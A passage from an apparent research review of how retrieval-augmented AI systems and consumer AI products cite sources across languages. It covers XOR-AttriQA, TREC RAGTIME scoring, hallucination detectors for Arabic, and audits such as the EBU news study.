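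Ki and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning has a practical drawback, because the training examples must specify which of the two conflicting answers is desired. In the experiment, the team knew this because it had written the false fact. A developer with two real news reports often would not know which was right, and might do better to train the model to cite both and point out the disagreement.

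## Judging support across languages with XOR-AttriQA

To test which document a model cites, an evaluator must first know which document supports the claim. Judging support is harder when the two are in different languages. Muller and colleagues were the first to study this problem, in 2023, using a dataset called XOR-AttriQA. It covers Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, but not Arabic.

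The system they tested, CORA, dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current ones. Its retriever searched Wikipedia in many languages at once, and the average number of passages it selected ranged from 5 for Bengali questions to 10 for Japanese ones. Nearly all of these passages were in English or the language of the question. A small language model then wrote a short answer in the user's language. CORA did not cite sources, so the team treated every passage the model had received as a possible citation.

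This produced about 10,000 combinations of a question, an answer and a passage. For each one, three raters first said whether they could understand the question and answer, then whether the passage supported the answer, and the majority decided.

### Judging in the user's language or in English

Suppose the question and answer are in Telugu and the passage is in English. To judge support in the user's language, the team used Google Translate to translate the passage into Telugu, then asked Telugu speakers whether it supported the answer. To judge support in English, they translated the question and answer instead and asked English speakers. When the passage was also in Telugu, the Telugu speakers read the original text, while the English speakers read everything in translation.

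Judging support in the user's language is closer to what a user would experience, but it is usually easier to organize judging in English because more raters are available.

| Language | Rater agreement, user's language | Rater agreement, English | Verdicts differ, all passages | Verdicts differ, English passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 91.9% | 87.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Finnish | 91.0% | 92.2% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
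| Japanese | 86.0% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Russian | 90.1% | 94.9% | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Telugu | 90.3% | 98.4% | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The 86% rater agreement is the rate at which individual raters agreed with the majority verdict. With three raters and two possible verdicts, at least two raters always agree with the majority, so the rate can't fall below about 67%, and 86% is weaker agreement than it sounds.

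The two procedures gave different verdicts in 4.1% to 10.5% of cases. Ordinary human error could explain much of this. If each rater independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, a panel of three reaches the wrong verdict 2.8% of the time. Two such panels would then disagree on about 5% of cases, even if they read the same text.

Muller and colleagues reviewed the data by hand and found no disagreement between verdicts caused by a translation error. They had suspected that translating an English passage might lose the detail that supported the answer, but in every language except Russian, the verdicts differed less often for English passages than for passages overall. The manual review is stronger evidence than these percentages, which don't compare translated cases with untranslated ones because every case involved translation under one procedure or the other.

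Some disagreements seem to come from what the raters already knew. One Telugu question, translated into English, asked how many countries are in the United States. CORA answered 50, and the passage described "a country composed of 50 states". English-speaking raters accepted this as support, but Telugu-speaking raters did not. Muller and colleagues suggest that people familiar with the United States read the question more loosely. The odd word "countries" may also come from the translation, in which case the two groups judged slightly different questions.

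Similar differences could arise in Arabic. An Arabic reader might accept a passage about "the two holy mosques" as support for a claim about Mecca and Medina, while an English reader might want the cities named. Muller and colleagues used the verdicts in the user's language as their reference labels, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether the source would satisfy the person who asked.

### Correct answers without support

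CORA's answers often lacked support even when they were correct. Of the Japanese answers that exactly matched the reference answer, 47% had no support in any passage the model received. The share was about 33% for Bengali and Russian, 20% for Finnish and 7% for Telugu. The Japanese figure is imprecise. It is consistent with 23 out of 49 answers, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 61%.

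A model can give a correct answer that the passage doesn't support because it learned the fact in training or guessed. Guesses are most likely to be right on yes-or-no questions. When asked in Japanese whether Karl Marx was a historian, CORA said yes, which matched the reference answer, but the passage only described Marxism as a system of socialist thought. In Bengali, the passages supported 35% of yes-or-no answers and 46% of other answers.

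More often, the passage was on the right subject but left out a necessary fact. When asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered Burmese, but the passage gave the history of Burmese and did not mention the Marma. A user who followed such a citation would find an article that looks relevant and might not notice the missing fact. Some other answers may have been supported by two passages together, which the raters would have missed because they judged each passage separately.

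Searching in English added little support. About 49% of the passages retrieved for Bengali questions were in English, but only 3.3% of the answers were supported by an English passage but not by any Bengali one. For Telugu, the figures were 40% and 0.3%. Muller and colleagues take this as a sign that search across languages needed to improve.

The opposite also occurred, where a passage supported an answer that differed from the reference. CORA's Telugu answer for the largest organ in the human body was the skin, which the passage supported, but the reference answer was the liver. An evaluator who checked only against the reference would have rejected a well-supported answer.

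CORA's percentages are weak evidence of how often current systems make these errors. But the differences between languages suggest that even if a model's Arabic and English answers are equally accurate, their sources may differ in quality.

### Checking support with an entailment model

Human raters can't check every answer a system produces, so Muller and colleagues tested ways to automate the judgment. One was an entailment model, which estimated the probability that the passage implied a sentence built from the question and answer, such as:

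*the answer to the question "Which is the largest organ in the human body?" is "the skin"*

If the probability exceeded a threshold, which the team had set on separate data, the passage counted as support.

The best entailment model worked only in English, so the team first translated any text in another language. The model was trained on about a million inference examples and matched the raters' majority verdict 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the language. The team also tuned PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, on only 250 of their own labeled examples. PaLM 2 processed the original texts without translation and matched the majority verdict 92% to 96% of the time, beating the entailment model in every language by only about half a percentage point to two points.

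These accuracies make the detectors look better than they are because most passages did not support the answer, so a detector that labels most passages unsupported will usually be right. Simply checking whether the answer's words appeared in the passage was 86% to 90% accurate. An older model, mT5, reached 94.5% in Japanese after tuning on the same 250 examples. But when given one supported and one unsupported case, it ranked the supported one higher only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. PaLM 2 did so 95% to 98% of the time and the entailment model 95% to 96%, so both could tell supported cases from unsupported ones.

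Translation can be essential for an English entailment model. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a similar model on part of XOR-AttriQA with and without translation. Without it, the model agreed with the raters on only 34% of Bengali cases and 50% of Telugu ones. With translation, agreement rose to about 83% for both. Agreement did not change for Finnish, rose 4 points for Japanese, and fell 4 points for Russian. These results don't predict how such a model would handle untranslated Arabic, so an evaluator would have to test it.

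Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found that translation also helps small language models judge evidence. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 25% of false Greek claims as refuted, and 64% after translation into English. For Romanian, the share rose from 18% to 51%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained only 4 points for Greek and 8 for Romanian. Both models still scored lower than they did on claims originally in English, though those were different claims. The scores covered only false claims, so a model that became more likely to reject any claim would also have appeared to improve.

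Shared words can mislead entailment models, and translation doesn't fix this. In an English example from Qi and colleagues, an answer said that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. The cited document said that the code stops the siren once it has gone off. The entailment model classified the document as support, although the document doesn't mention prevention.

### Choosing a better passage to cite

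A support detector can also improve citations. Muller and colleagues left CORA's answers unchanged, used the entailment model to score each retrieved passage, and cited the highest-scoring passage instead of the one the retriever had ranked first. The table shows the share of answers that the human raters judged to be supported.

| Language | Retriever's first passage | Entailment model's first passage | Any retrieved passage |
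|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 27.9% | 39.2% | 45.6% |
| Finnish | 38.7% | 46.0% | 50.9% |
| Japanese | 11.8% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Russian | 27.5% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Telugu | 23.3% | 30.3% | 31.7% |

On average, the share rose from 26% to 37%, and choosing the passage perfectly would have raised it only to 41%. Muller and colleagues report an average improvement of 56%, but much of that comes from Japanese, which started very low and more than doubled.

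Re-ranking can't help when no retrieved passage supports the answer, which was true of more than half of all answers. A system could use the same scores to withhold those answers or warn the user. Re-ranking also selects a passage that agrees with the answer, whether or not the model used it, so it can produce citations that Wallat and colleagues call correct but unfaithful.

Qi and colleagues instead tried to identify the passages that had influenced the answer. Their method compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved passages to find the words in the answer that depend on them, then traces those words back to particular passages. Its best version agreed with the raters 87% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the entailment model with translation. The method doesn't need translation or a separate detector, but it needs access to the model's internal computations,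 which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside evaluators for their main products.

### Detectors tested in Arabic

More recent detectors mark the words in an answer that are wrong or unsupported, and several studies have tested them in Arabic. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, trained a small model on answers in 14 languages, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. They measured average precision, which is 100 if the detector ranks every unsupported character above every supported one. The detector scored 70.7 in Arabic and 84.9 in English. Training it only on the Arabic examples lowered its Arabic score to 57.1, so the examples in other languages helped considerably.

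The lower Arabic score does not prove that errors are harder to detect in Arabic. GPT-4o wrote the labels for this test, and people checked only a sample of the English labels. On Mu-SHROOM, a test with human labels, the same detector did better in Arabic (82.4) than in English (72.3). Average precision also depends on how much of the text is wrong, which can differ between languages.

A detector's score on artificial errors can greatly overstate how well it would match human judgment. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a detector on texts with artificially inserted errors. On Arabic answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, its F1 score was 82.5% against GPT-4's own labels but only 61.6% against human annotators' labels. In the four other languages with human labels, the score fell by 11 to 25 points.

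Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also used the detector, with a correction for its mistakes, to estimate how often 11 small open models hallucinated in 30 languages. They found no link between the amount of text available in a language and the share of hallucinated words. This is evidence against assuming that answers contain more errors in languages with less training data, although the estimates depend on the accuracy of the detector and the correction.

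Another approach is to combine several models. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model mark suspicious words and three others vote on them. Their system came first in Arabic in the Mu-SHROOM competition.

Detection is harder without a source to compare against. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false Arabic answers, in which systems could not look anything up and were limited to 13 billion parameters. Given one false and one correct answer, the best system rated the false one as more likely to be false about 77% of the time. On XOR-AttriQA, where detectors could read the passage, the tuned PaLM 2 and the best entailment model both scored at least 95% on the equivalent measure. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, partly because many of the Arabic questions were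 chosen as ones models were likely to get wrong.

Human judgment is still the standard for testing these detectors. Alansari and Luqman had native speakers compare Arabic summaries by 12 models with the original news articles. The most common errors were invented details and statements that contradicted or strayed from the article. *MEMERAG* (2025) provides expert judgments in several languages on whether answers follow from retrieved passages, which developers can use to test automatic judges. Its questions are realistic because they came from native speakers, but they differ between languages, so a judge's scores in two languages can't be compared directly.

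None of these studies gives separate results for Arabic answers checked against English sources. A detector's score on Arabic text alone is a poor substitute, because the detector might work well in both languages and still fail to match a claim in one with evidence in the other.

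## English reports from Arabic sources in the TREC RAGTIME evaluation

The most direct way to check an English claim against an Arabic source is to ask someone who reads both languages. In 2025, the RAGTIME evaluation collected about 17,000 human judgments of citations, assigning each source to an assessor who could read its original language.

RAGTIME is a track, or competition on a particular problem, in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). At TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives research teams the same documents and tasks and scores their systems in the same way. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's first year, in which systems received requests in English and wrote English reports that cited news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

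RAGTIME tests whether systems accurately report the content of Arabic documents in English. It does not test whether they stay accurate when they write in Arabic, including the reverse case of an Arabic answer that cites English sources.

### Requests, documents and reports

The collection contains 1,000,095 news stories in each language, from August 2021 to July 2024. English has more text than Arabic because its stories average 3,100 characters, compared with 1,740 for Arabic stories.

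Each request described the person asking and what the report should contain. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wanted to know the theories about how the Inca built Machu Picchu. Each also set a limit of either 2,000 characters, for a short report, or 10,000, for a long one.

NIST's assessors wrote the requests in pairs. Each assessor could read English and one of the other three languages. They looked for subjects with essential information in at least two of the four languages, so some requests may have had little or no useful material in Arabic.

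The teams submitted 61 runs, each a full set of reports from one system. Of these, 47 used documents in all four languages and 14 used only the English ones.

### How the assessors scored a report

The scoring follows ARGUE, a framework that Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*. ARGUE rewards a report for answering the questions that matter to the person who requested it and for citing documents that contain the answers. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that a sentence repeating earlier information needs no citation under ARGUE, and that a report can earn credit for correctly stating that the collection doesn't answer a question.

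The RAGTIME assessors worked in four steps:

1. They read documents that the systems had found or cited, marked the useful facts and translated them into English.
2. From these facts they wrote "nuggets", short questions with answers that a good report should include. There were 16 per request on average.
3. For each report sentence and each document it cited, an assessor who read the document's language decided whether the document supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all.
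4. They recorded which nuggets each sentence answered.

In the third step, someone who reads Arabic compared the English sentence with the original Arabic story, without the machine translations that Muller and colleagues relied on.

The evaluation combines these judgments into two scores. Sentence support is the share of a report's sentences that count as supported, and a sentence counts only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. Nugget coverage is the share of nuggets that the report answers correctly in a supported sentence.

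Suppose a report on a new desalination plant has five sentences, and the assessors have written four nuggets, on the plant's capacity, cost, builder and opening date.

| Sentence | Nugget answered | Documents cited | Judgment | Counts as supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capacity | Arabic | Full | Yes |
| 2 | Cost | Arabic, English | Full, partial | No |
| 3 | None | Russian | Full | Yes |
| 4 | Builder | Chinese | None | No |
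| 5 | Capacity, again | English | Full | Yes |

Sentence support is 3/5, or 60%. The report mentions three of the four nuggets, but only the capacity appears in a supported sentence, so nugget coverage is 1/4, or 25%.

Sentence 2 fails even though the Arabic story fully supports it. It would have passed without the English citation, so the rule favors systems that cite one document per sentence. If each citation has an 80% chance of fully supporting its sentence, independently of the others, a sentence with one citation passes 80% of the time and a sentence with three passes 51% of the time. The team with the lowest support scores cited more than three documents per sentence on average, but this alone can't explain why at most 13% of its sentences passed.

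A sentence that correctly combines facts from two documents also fails under the rule. If an Arabic story gives the plant's cost and a Russian one gives its opening date, each supports only half of a sentence that states both. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that RAGTIME's predecessor had the same limitation because assessors judged one document at a time. The problem is harder to fix with several source languages, since an assessor would need to read both Arabic and Russian to judge the two stories together.

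### Human and automatic scores

Having people judge long reports is too expensive, so the organizers also used Auto-ARGUE, which replaces the assessors' last two steps with a language model, here Llama 3 70B. The model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a report answers each nugget and whether each citation supports its sentence (Dietz and Yang, *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*). People must still write the nuggets, so *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) calls such an evaluation only partially automated.

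Short reports received both kinds of score, so the two can be compared. The table shows five of the runs.

| Run | Support, human-based | Support, Auto-ARGUE | Coverage, human-based | Coverage, Auto-ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, best Crucible run | 64% | 93% | 18% | 35% |
| Organizers' baseline | 55% | 77% | 23% | 50% |
| GenAIus, cluster method | 52% | 76% | 22% | 39% |
| NC State, round robin | 31% | 73% | 23% | 43% |
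| WueRAG, English documents only | 53% | 80% | 15% | 37% |

The first run had the highest human-based support score of all 61 runs. Half of the 47 multilingual runs scored 43% or less, and only 14 scored above 50%. Auto-ARGUE's median support score was 77%, and its score was higher than the human-based one for all but one of the multilingual runs.

Every run covered less than a quarter of the nuggets on the human-based scores. The overview also combines support and coverage into an F1 score, but its human-based F1 figures are about half what the support and coverage figures would give, possibly because of a calculation error, so the separate figures are safer to use.

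Lawrie and colleagues compared how the two methods rank the runs, using Kendall's τ. If *C* is the number of pairs of runs that both methods put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

The methods ordered about 83% of pairs the same way for sentence support (τ = 0.66). For nugget coverage, τ was 0.55.

Kendall's τ depends only on order, so a judge can rank systems well while scoring all of them too high. The human-based support scores of three of the multilingual runs were 64%, 42% and 28%. Auto-ARGUE gave them 93%, 76% and 60%. The order is the same, so τ for these three is 1, but each Auto-ARGUE score is at least 29 points higher. A developer could use Auto-ARGUE to choose between these systems, but shouldn't tell users that 93% of the sentences in the best one's reports have full support.

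Even the ranking is only moderately reliable. Auto-ARGUE gave one Crucible run 94% and the organizers' baseline 77%, while the human-based scores for both were 55%. The rank correlation fell to 0.52 when swaps between runs with similar scores were given less weight, so near-ties don't explain the disagreements. For scores on individual topics, the ordinary correlation was 0.44, so Auto-ARGUE is a weaker guide to whether a particular report is well supported than to which system is better overall.

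A system can also raise its automatic score by checking its own sentences the way the judge does. Dietz and Yang warn of this circularity and left a verification step out of their 2026 version of Crucible because of it. This may have raised some scores in 2025, when several people worked on both Auto-ARGUE and Crucible. But it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since the NC State run in the table gained more from the automatic judge than the best Crucible run did.

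### A third of the human judgments are missing

An error in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence-document pairs without a human judgment, so the organizers had GPT-5 Mini judge them. The scores are therefore "human-based" rather than entirely human. The organizers tested the model on 1,000 pairs that people had already judged and found a precision and recall of about 0.81. If the recall refers to the "supported" label, the model accepted about 81% of the pairs that the assessors had accepted. The organizers found similar agreement when they rechecked a small sample of the assessors' work, so the human labels are uncertain too.

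To see how much the missing judgments mattered, Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the support scores twice, once counting every missing judgment as support (optimistic) and once counting none as support (pessimistic). The published scores ranked the runs much more like the pessimistic scores (τ = 0.91) than the optimistic ones (τ = 0.48). The organizers conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict.

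If so, part of the gap between the human-based scores and Auto-ARGUE's comes from GPT-5 Mini rather than the assessors. In an extreme case, each sentence would have one citation, 32% of the sentences would lack a human judgment, and the model would reject all of those. A score of 64% would then mean that the assessors had accepted 64 of every 68 sentences they judged, or 94%, about the same as Auto-ARGUE's figure for the best run.

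The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that accepts about 81% of supported pairs would not reject nearly all of them. The missing judgments were probably also spread unevenly across runs. Still, 64% is more likely too low than too high, and the true difference between assessors and Auto-ARGUE may be well below 29 points.

Scores based only on the pairs that people judged would help to settle this. NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) provides the annotations for each run, including whether each citation was correct. Other researchers could use these to calculate the scores if the files show which labels came from the model.

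### Whether citation accuracy is nearly solved

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem, as long as systems include reasonable checks, and that covering the nuggets is harder. The automatic scores fit this view. Auto-ARGUE judged more than 90% of the sentences to be supported in each of ten multilingual runs, while none covered more than half the nuggets.

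The human-based scores don't fit it. In the best run, more than a third of the sentences failed. Some of those sentences were partly supported or were rejected by a strict model, but the median run scored only 43%. Even if GPT-5 Mini had wrongly rejected every pair it judged, and the gaps were spread evenly, the median run would have scored only about 75%.

According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), WueRAG must attach a citation to every factual claim, and a filter then deletes any sentence it can't verify. WueRAG had the best results of the English-only runs, but even with this filter, its human-assessed support was only 53%.

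Both the documents and the reports were in English in that case, so translation cannot have caused the citation failures. Another team, from the IDA Center for Computing Sciences (IDACCS), also cited only English stories in its short reports, and their support scores ranged from 22% to 47%. The Johns Hopkins team with the best-supported run cited stories in all four languages. Because these teams used different systems, the comparison can't show that foreign-language sources do no harm, but it does show that many citations fail even when the source and the report are in the same language.

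A report can also be well supported without being useful. One English-only run scored 97% for support with Auto-ARGUE, so its sentences may have matched their sources, but it covered about 1% of the nuggets, which means it answered almost nothing the reader had asked.

### How many citations went to each language

Most teams cited English stories more than Arabic ones. The table shows the average number of different documents that each report cited.

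| Team and report length | Arabic | Chinese | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Crucible, short | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| GenAIus, short | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| NC State, short | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Central South University, short | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| IDACCS, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| IDACCS, long | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In the short reports of six of the nine multilingual teams, 42% to 53% of these citations were to English documents and 18% to 22% were to Arabic ones, although each language makes up a quarter of the collection.

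Unlike a controlled test such as Ki and colleagues', these counts alone can't show that the models preferred English. The English stories are longer, so they can contain more of the relevant facts, and a request needed good material in only two languages. The search step may also have favored English, because some teams relied on the organizers' search service, whose model was trained on English.

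The IDACCS rows show how much a system's design affects which languages it cites. The team cited only English stories in its short reports, but cited stories in all four languages almost equally in its long ones. It had experimented with searching each language separately, which may explain the even split.

### Support by document language

The overview doesn't give support scores by document language, so it doesn't show whether citations of Arabic stories failed more often than citations of English ones. The 2024 pilot scored reports separately by source language, because each report could cite stories in only one language (Chinese, Persian or Russian), but it didn't include Arabic.

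Researchers could calculate the missing scores from NIST's annotations by looking up the language of each cited document. They would have to interpret any difference with care, because different assessors judged the Arabic and Russian documents, and one group may have been stricter. The missing judgments may also be more common in one language. Systems also chose what to cite, so they may have used Arabic stories for different kinds of claims, such as local details that no English story reported.

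### Results from 2026

The 2026 RAG4Reports workshop reused the collection, including its Arabic part, for a new competition in writing English reports. The competition's scores come from Auto-ARGUE, so they probably overstate real support.

Among the 16 runs that Dietz and Yang list, sentence support ranged from 4% to 97%. Their own system, a new version of Crucible, scored highest by copying passages word for word from the cited documents. When it wrote its own sentences from the same list of questions, support fell to 68%. Copying also gave slightly better nugget coverage, 47% against 43%, because the copied passages contained extra facts that the assessors had considered important.

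Copying prevents errors that arise when a model rewords a source, such as leaving out the word "adult" in the migraine example. But it can't fully protect an English report based on Arabic stories, because the copied passage still has to be translated, and translation can introduce the same errors.

The workshop also invited teams to build better automatic judges. Dietz and Yang list 20 alternatives, none of which matched the 2025 ranking of systems as well as Auto-ARGUE. The best had a τ of 0.56, compared with 0.64 for Auto-ARGUE's F1 score. Teams could have their judges read either the original documents or English translations, so that the organizers could study the effect of document language. The published list of results doesn't separate the two.

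RAGTIME continued in 2026 without Arabic. NIST's call for participation in TREC 2026 lists the track's languages as English, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November, and the track's results do not appear to be public yet.

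## Sources that consumer AI products show in different languages

The RAGTIME systems searched a fixed collection of news stories for a competition. Most people use products such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, which search the live web and have their own rules about how many links to show. Outside researchers can't inspect how these products search, but they can record what a user sees.

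### Counting sources in seven languages

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put 20 everyday mental health questions in English to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results. Native speakers translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. These three questions were about how doctors diagnose depression, what crisis resources exist for people with suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information are most trustworthy. The study did not include Arabic.

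The team asked each question ten times on each product, five times as written and five times with "List your Sources." added. This produced 600 answers in English and 90 in each of the other languages, or 1,140 in total. The testers stayed logged out and used private browsing where possible, so their search history would not affect the answers.

Seven people recorded every source that an answer displayed, whether as a link in the text, a source button or an entry in a list at the end. A program then extracted each source's web address and reduced it to its main domain, so that all pages of the US National Institutes of Health counted as one domain. The 15,942 citations pointed to 1,713 domains.

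On the three questions asked in every language, answers had 12.3 sources on average in English and 9.2 in the other languages. Spanish had the most of these, with 11.2, and Twi the fewest, with 7.1. The products behaved very differently:

- ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi. It gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones.
- Google AI Overview gave no sources in 30% of its Hindi answers.
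- Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

Each of these percentages comes from 30 answers. ChatGPT's 33% for Twi is 10 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 51%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 30 answers cover only three questions. The results also depended somewhat on who recorded them. Across all languages, ChatGPT gave no sources in 14.5% of its answers, but this figure ranged from 8% to 17% when the team left out one tester at a time.

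Showing fewer sources doesn't necessarily mean worse sourcing, because four links that support an answer are more useful than 17 that don't. ChatGPT's English average was also unusually high. The other two products averaged about 9.7 sources on the same English questions, close to the average for the other languages.

An answer with no sources is a clearer failure because the reader has nothing to check. A shortage of online material can't fully explain these cases, since there is plenty of health information online in Japanese. ChatGPT may sometimes have answered from its training data instead of searching.

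Sometimes a search produces no AI answer at all. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) describes a test of 500 English questions and their Chinese translations on both search engines. Baidu, a Chinese company, produced an AI overview for only 20 of the English questions. An evaluator who recorded the other 480 as answers without sources would be wrong, because Baidu gave no AI overview for them.

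### Local pages and pages in the reader's language

Nguyen and colleagues also used two measures to estimate how many cited pages suited the language of the question. The narrower measure counts a page if its domain belongs to a country associated with the language, such as .jp for Japanese. The broader one also counts pages on other domains if the web address contains a sign of the language, such as a language code or words in its script. The Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site, counts only under the broader measure.

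The share of suitable pages depends heavily on the measure used. For Twi, it was 2.5% under the narrower measure and 37.6% under the broader one, or roughly 16 and 240 of about 640 citations. For Spanish, it rose from 11.3% to 46.2%.

Neither measure shows whether a reader could understand the page, because both use only its address. An English page counts as suitable for a Twi speaker if it is on a Ghanaian domain or if its address includes a Twi language setting. Arabic would raise the same problems. Many government sites in the United Arab Emirates have English pages on the country's domain, while Al Jazeera's Arabic site uses a .net domain, which belongs to no country.

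Nguyen and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital material exists in them. Under the narrower measure, the share was 38% for Japanese and Spanish together, 21% for Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3% for Twi and Nepali. Individual languages don't all follow this decline. Spanish had only 11.3%, so Japanese must have had at least about 65%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the products cite whatever authoritative material exists in a language, wherever it comes from. Japan has many health institutions that publish online, whereas answers in Spanish relied heavily on translated pages from the US government.

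A page in the reader's language can still be unhelpful if it was written for another country. Someone in Mexico who asks for crisis resources needs a phone line that works in Mexico, and a Spanish page written for people in the United States may not list one. The same could happen in Arabic, an official language of more than 20 countries. The testers were all in the United States, so the products may have shown them more American pages than a user in Mexico City or Cairo would see.

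### News answers judged by journalists

Nguyen and colleagues did not check whether the links worked or whether the pages supported the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists judge this for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Arabic was not one of them, and the BBC took part only in English. Each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, translating them where necessary. Each broadcaster also instructed the products to use its reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the block for the test.

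The answers date from May and June 2025. The 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them on accuracy, sourcing, whether they separated opinion from fact, whether they added opinions that were not in the source, and whether they gave enough context. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%, which made sourcing the most common fault.

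| Product | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. Without it, the overall rate would be 18%. The sourcing figure counts both answers whose sources didn't support their claims and answers that gave no direct link. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, often by writing "according to" a broadcaster without a link. The EBU suggests that the instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged this, so Gemini might do better on ordinary questions.

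Other failures affected all four products. Perplexity's answer to the German broadcaster ARD attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal to ARD's news program *Tagesschau*, but the cited article did not contain that description. Some products also generated plausible but fake links to the broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link would think NRK had quietly removed an article.

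These error rates are probably out of date. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, and all four companies have updated their products since. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no follow-up appears to be public yet. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

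### Differences between languages in the EBU study

The share of answers with a significant sourcing problem ranged from 14% for one broadcaster to 51% for another. Each evaluation covered about 120 answers, so chance alone would usually move a rate of 31% by no more than 8 points in either direction. The differences are therefore too large to be explained by chance alone, but they may not come from language. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. Some journalists may have been stricter than others, and some broadcasters' sites may be easier to search.

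Two of the evaluations in English show how large such differences can be. The BBC found significant problems in 37% of the answers it evaluated. The German international broadcaster DW found them in 53%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions of its own, but since a 16-point gap can appear within one language, a similar gap between two languages would be weak evidence of a language effect.

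Missing links are better evidence because a program can find them by searching each answer for a web address, without judging quality. The EBU found that English answers lacked a direct link significantly less often than answers in all languages combined. This agrees with the results for ChatGPT in Twi and Japanese, although the two studies used different subjects and were a year apart.

Some broadcasters also noticed that answers tended to rely on English sources. The Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that most answers relied on English summaries, even though the prompt had asked for GPB's own Georgian reporting. GPB's observation is not based on a count.

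### What counting and judging can each show

Counting sources is quick and consistent. A team of volunteers recorded nearly 16,000 citations in less than a month, and another team could repeat the count in Arabic and compare the figures directly. But an irrelevant source raises the average number of sources per answer as much as a good one does. One English question about anxiety medication produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. A Hindi question about diagnosing depression produced a link to tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because a common depression test is called the Hamilton scale.

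Perplexity shows a steady number of sources across languages, which Nguyen and colleagues think is because the product is designed to show a fixed number of source cards. If so, the count is weak evidence of whether sources in Twi are as good as those in English. In the EBU study, Perplexity gave the Flemish broadcaster VRT nine sources for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The answer referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

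Journalists can catch these failures, but participants in the EBU study said that checking a single answer could take several hours. Each journalist read only the answers in their own language, so nobody could tell whether German and Georgian evaluators would have rated the same answer the same way.

Counting sources and having journalists check them can also lead to different conclusions. If a product showed ten sources in English and five in Arabic, the count would suggest that Arabic readers get worse sourcing. But journalists might find that all five Arabic sources supported the answer and only four of the English ones did.

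### An audit that includes Arabic

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) included Arabic in a test of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Every day for 14 days in February 2026, a program wrote 25 questions from that day's stories on each of six BBC services. Of these questions, 350 came from BBC Arabic, whose journalists report independently of the English service. The models could search the web and were told to cite any sources they used.

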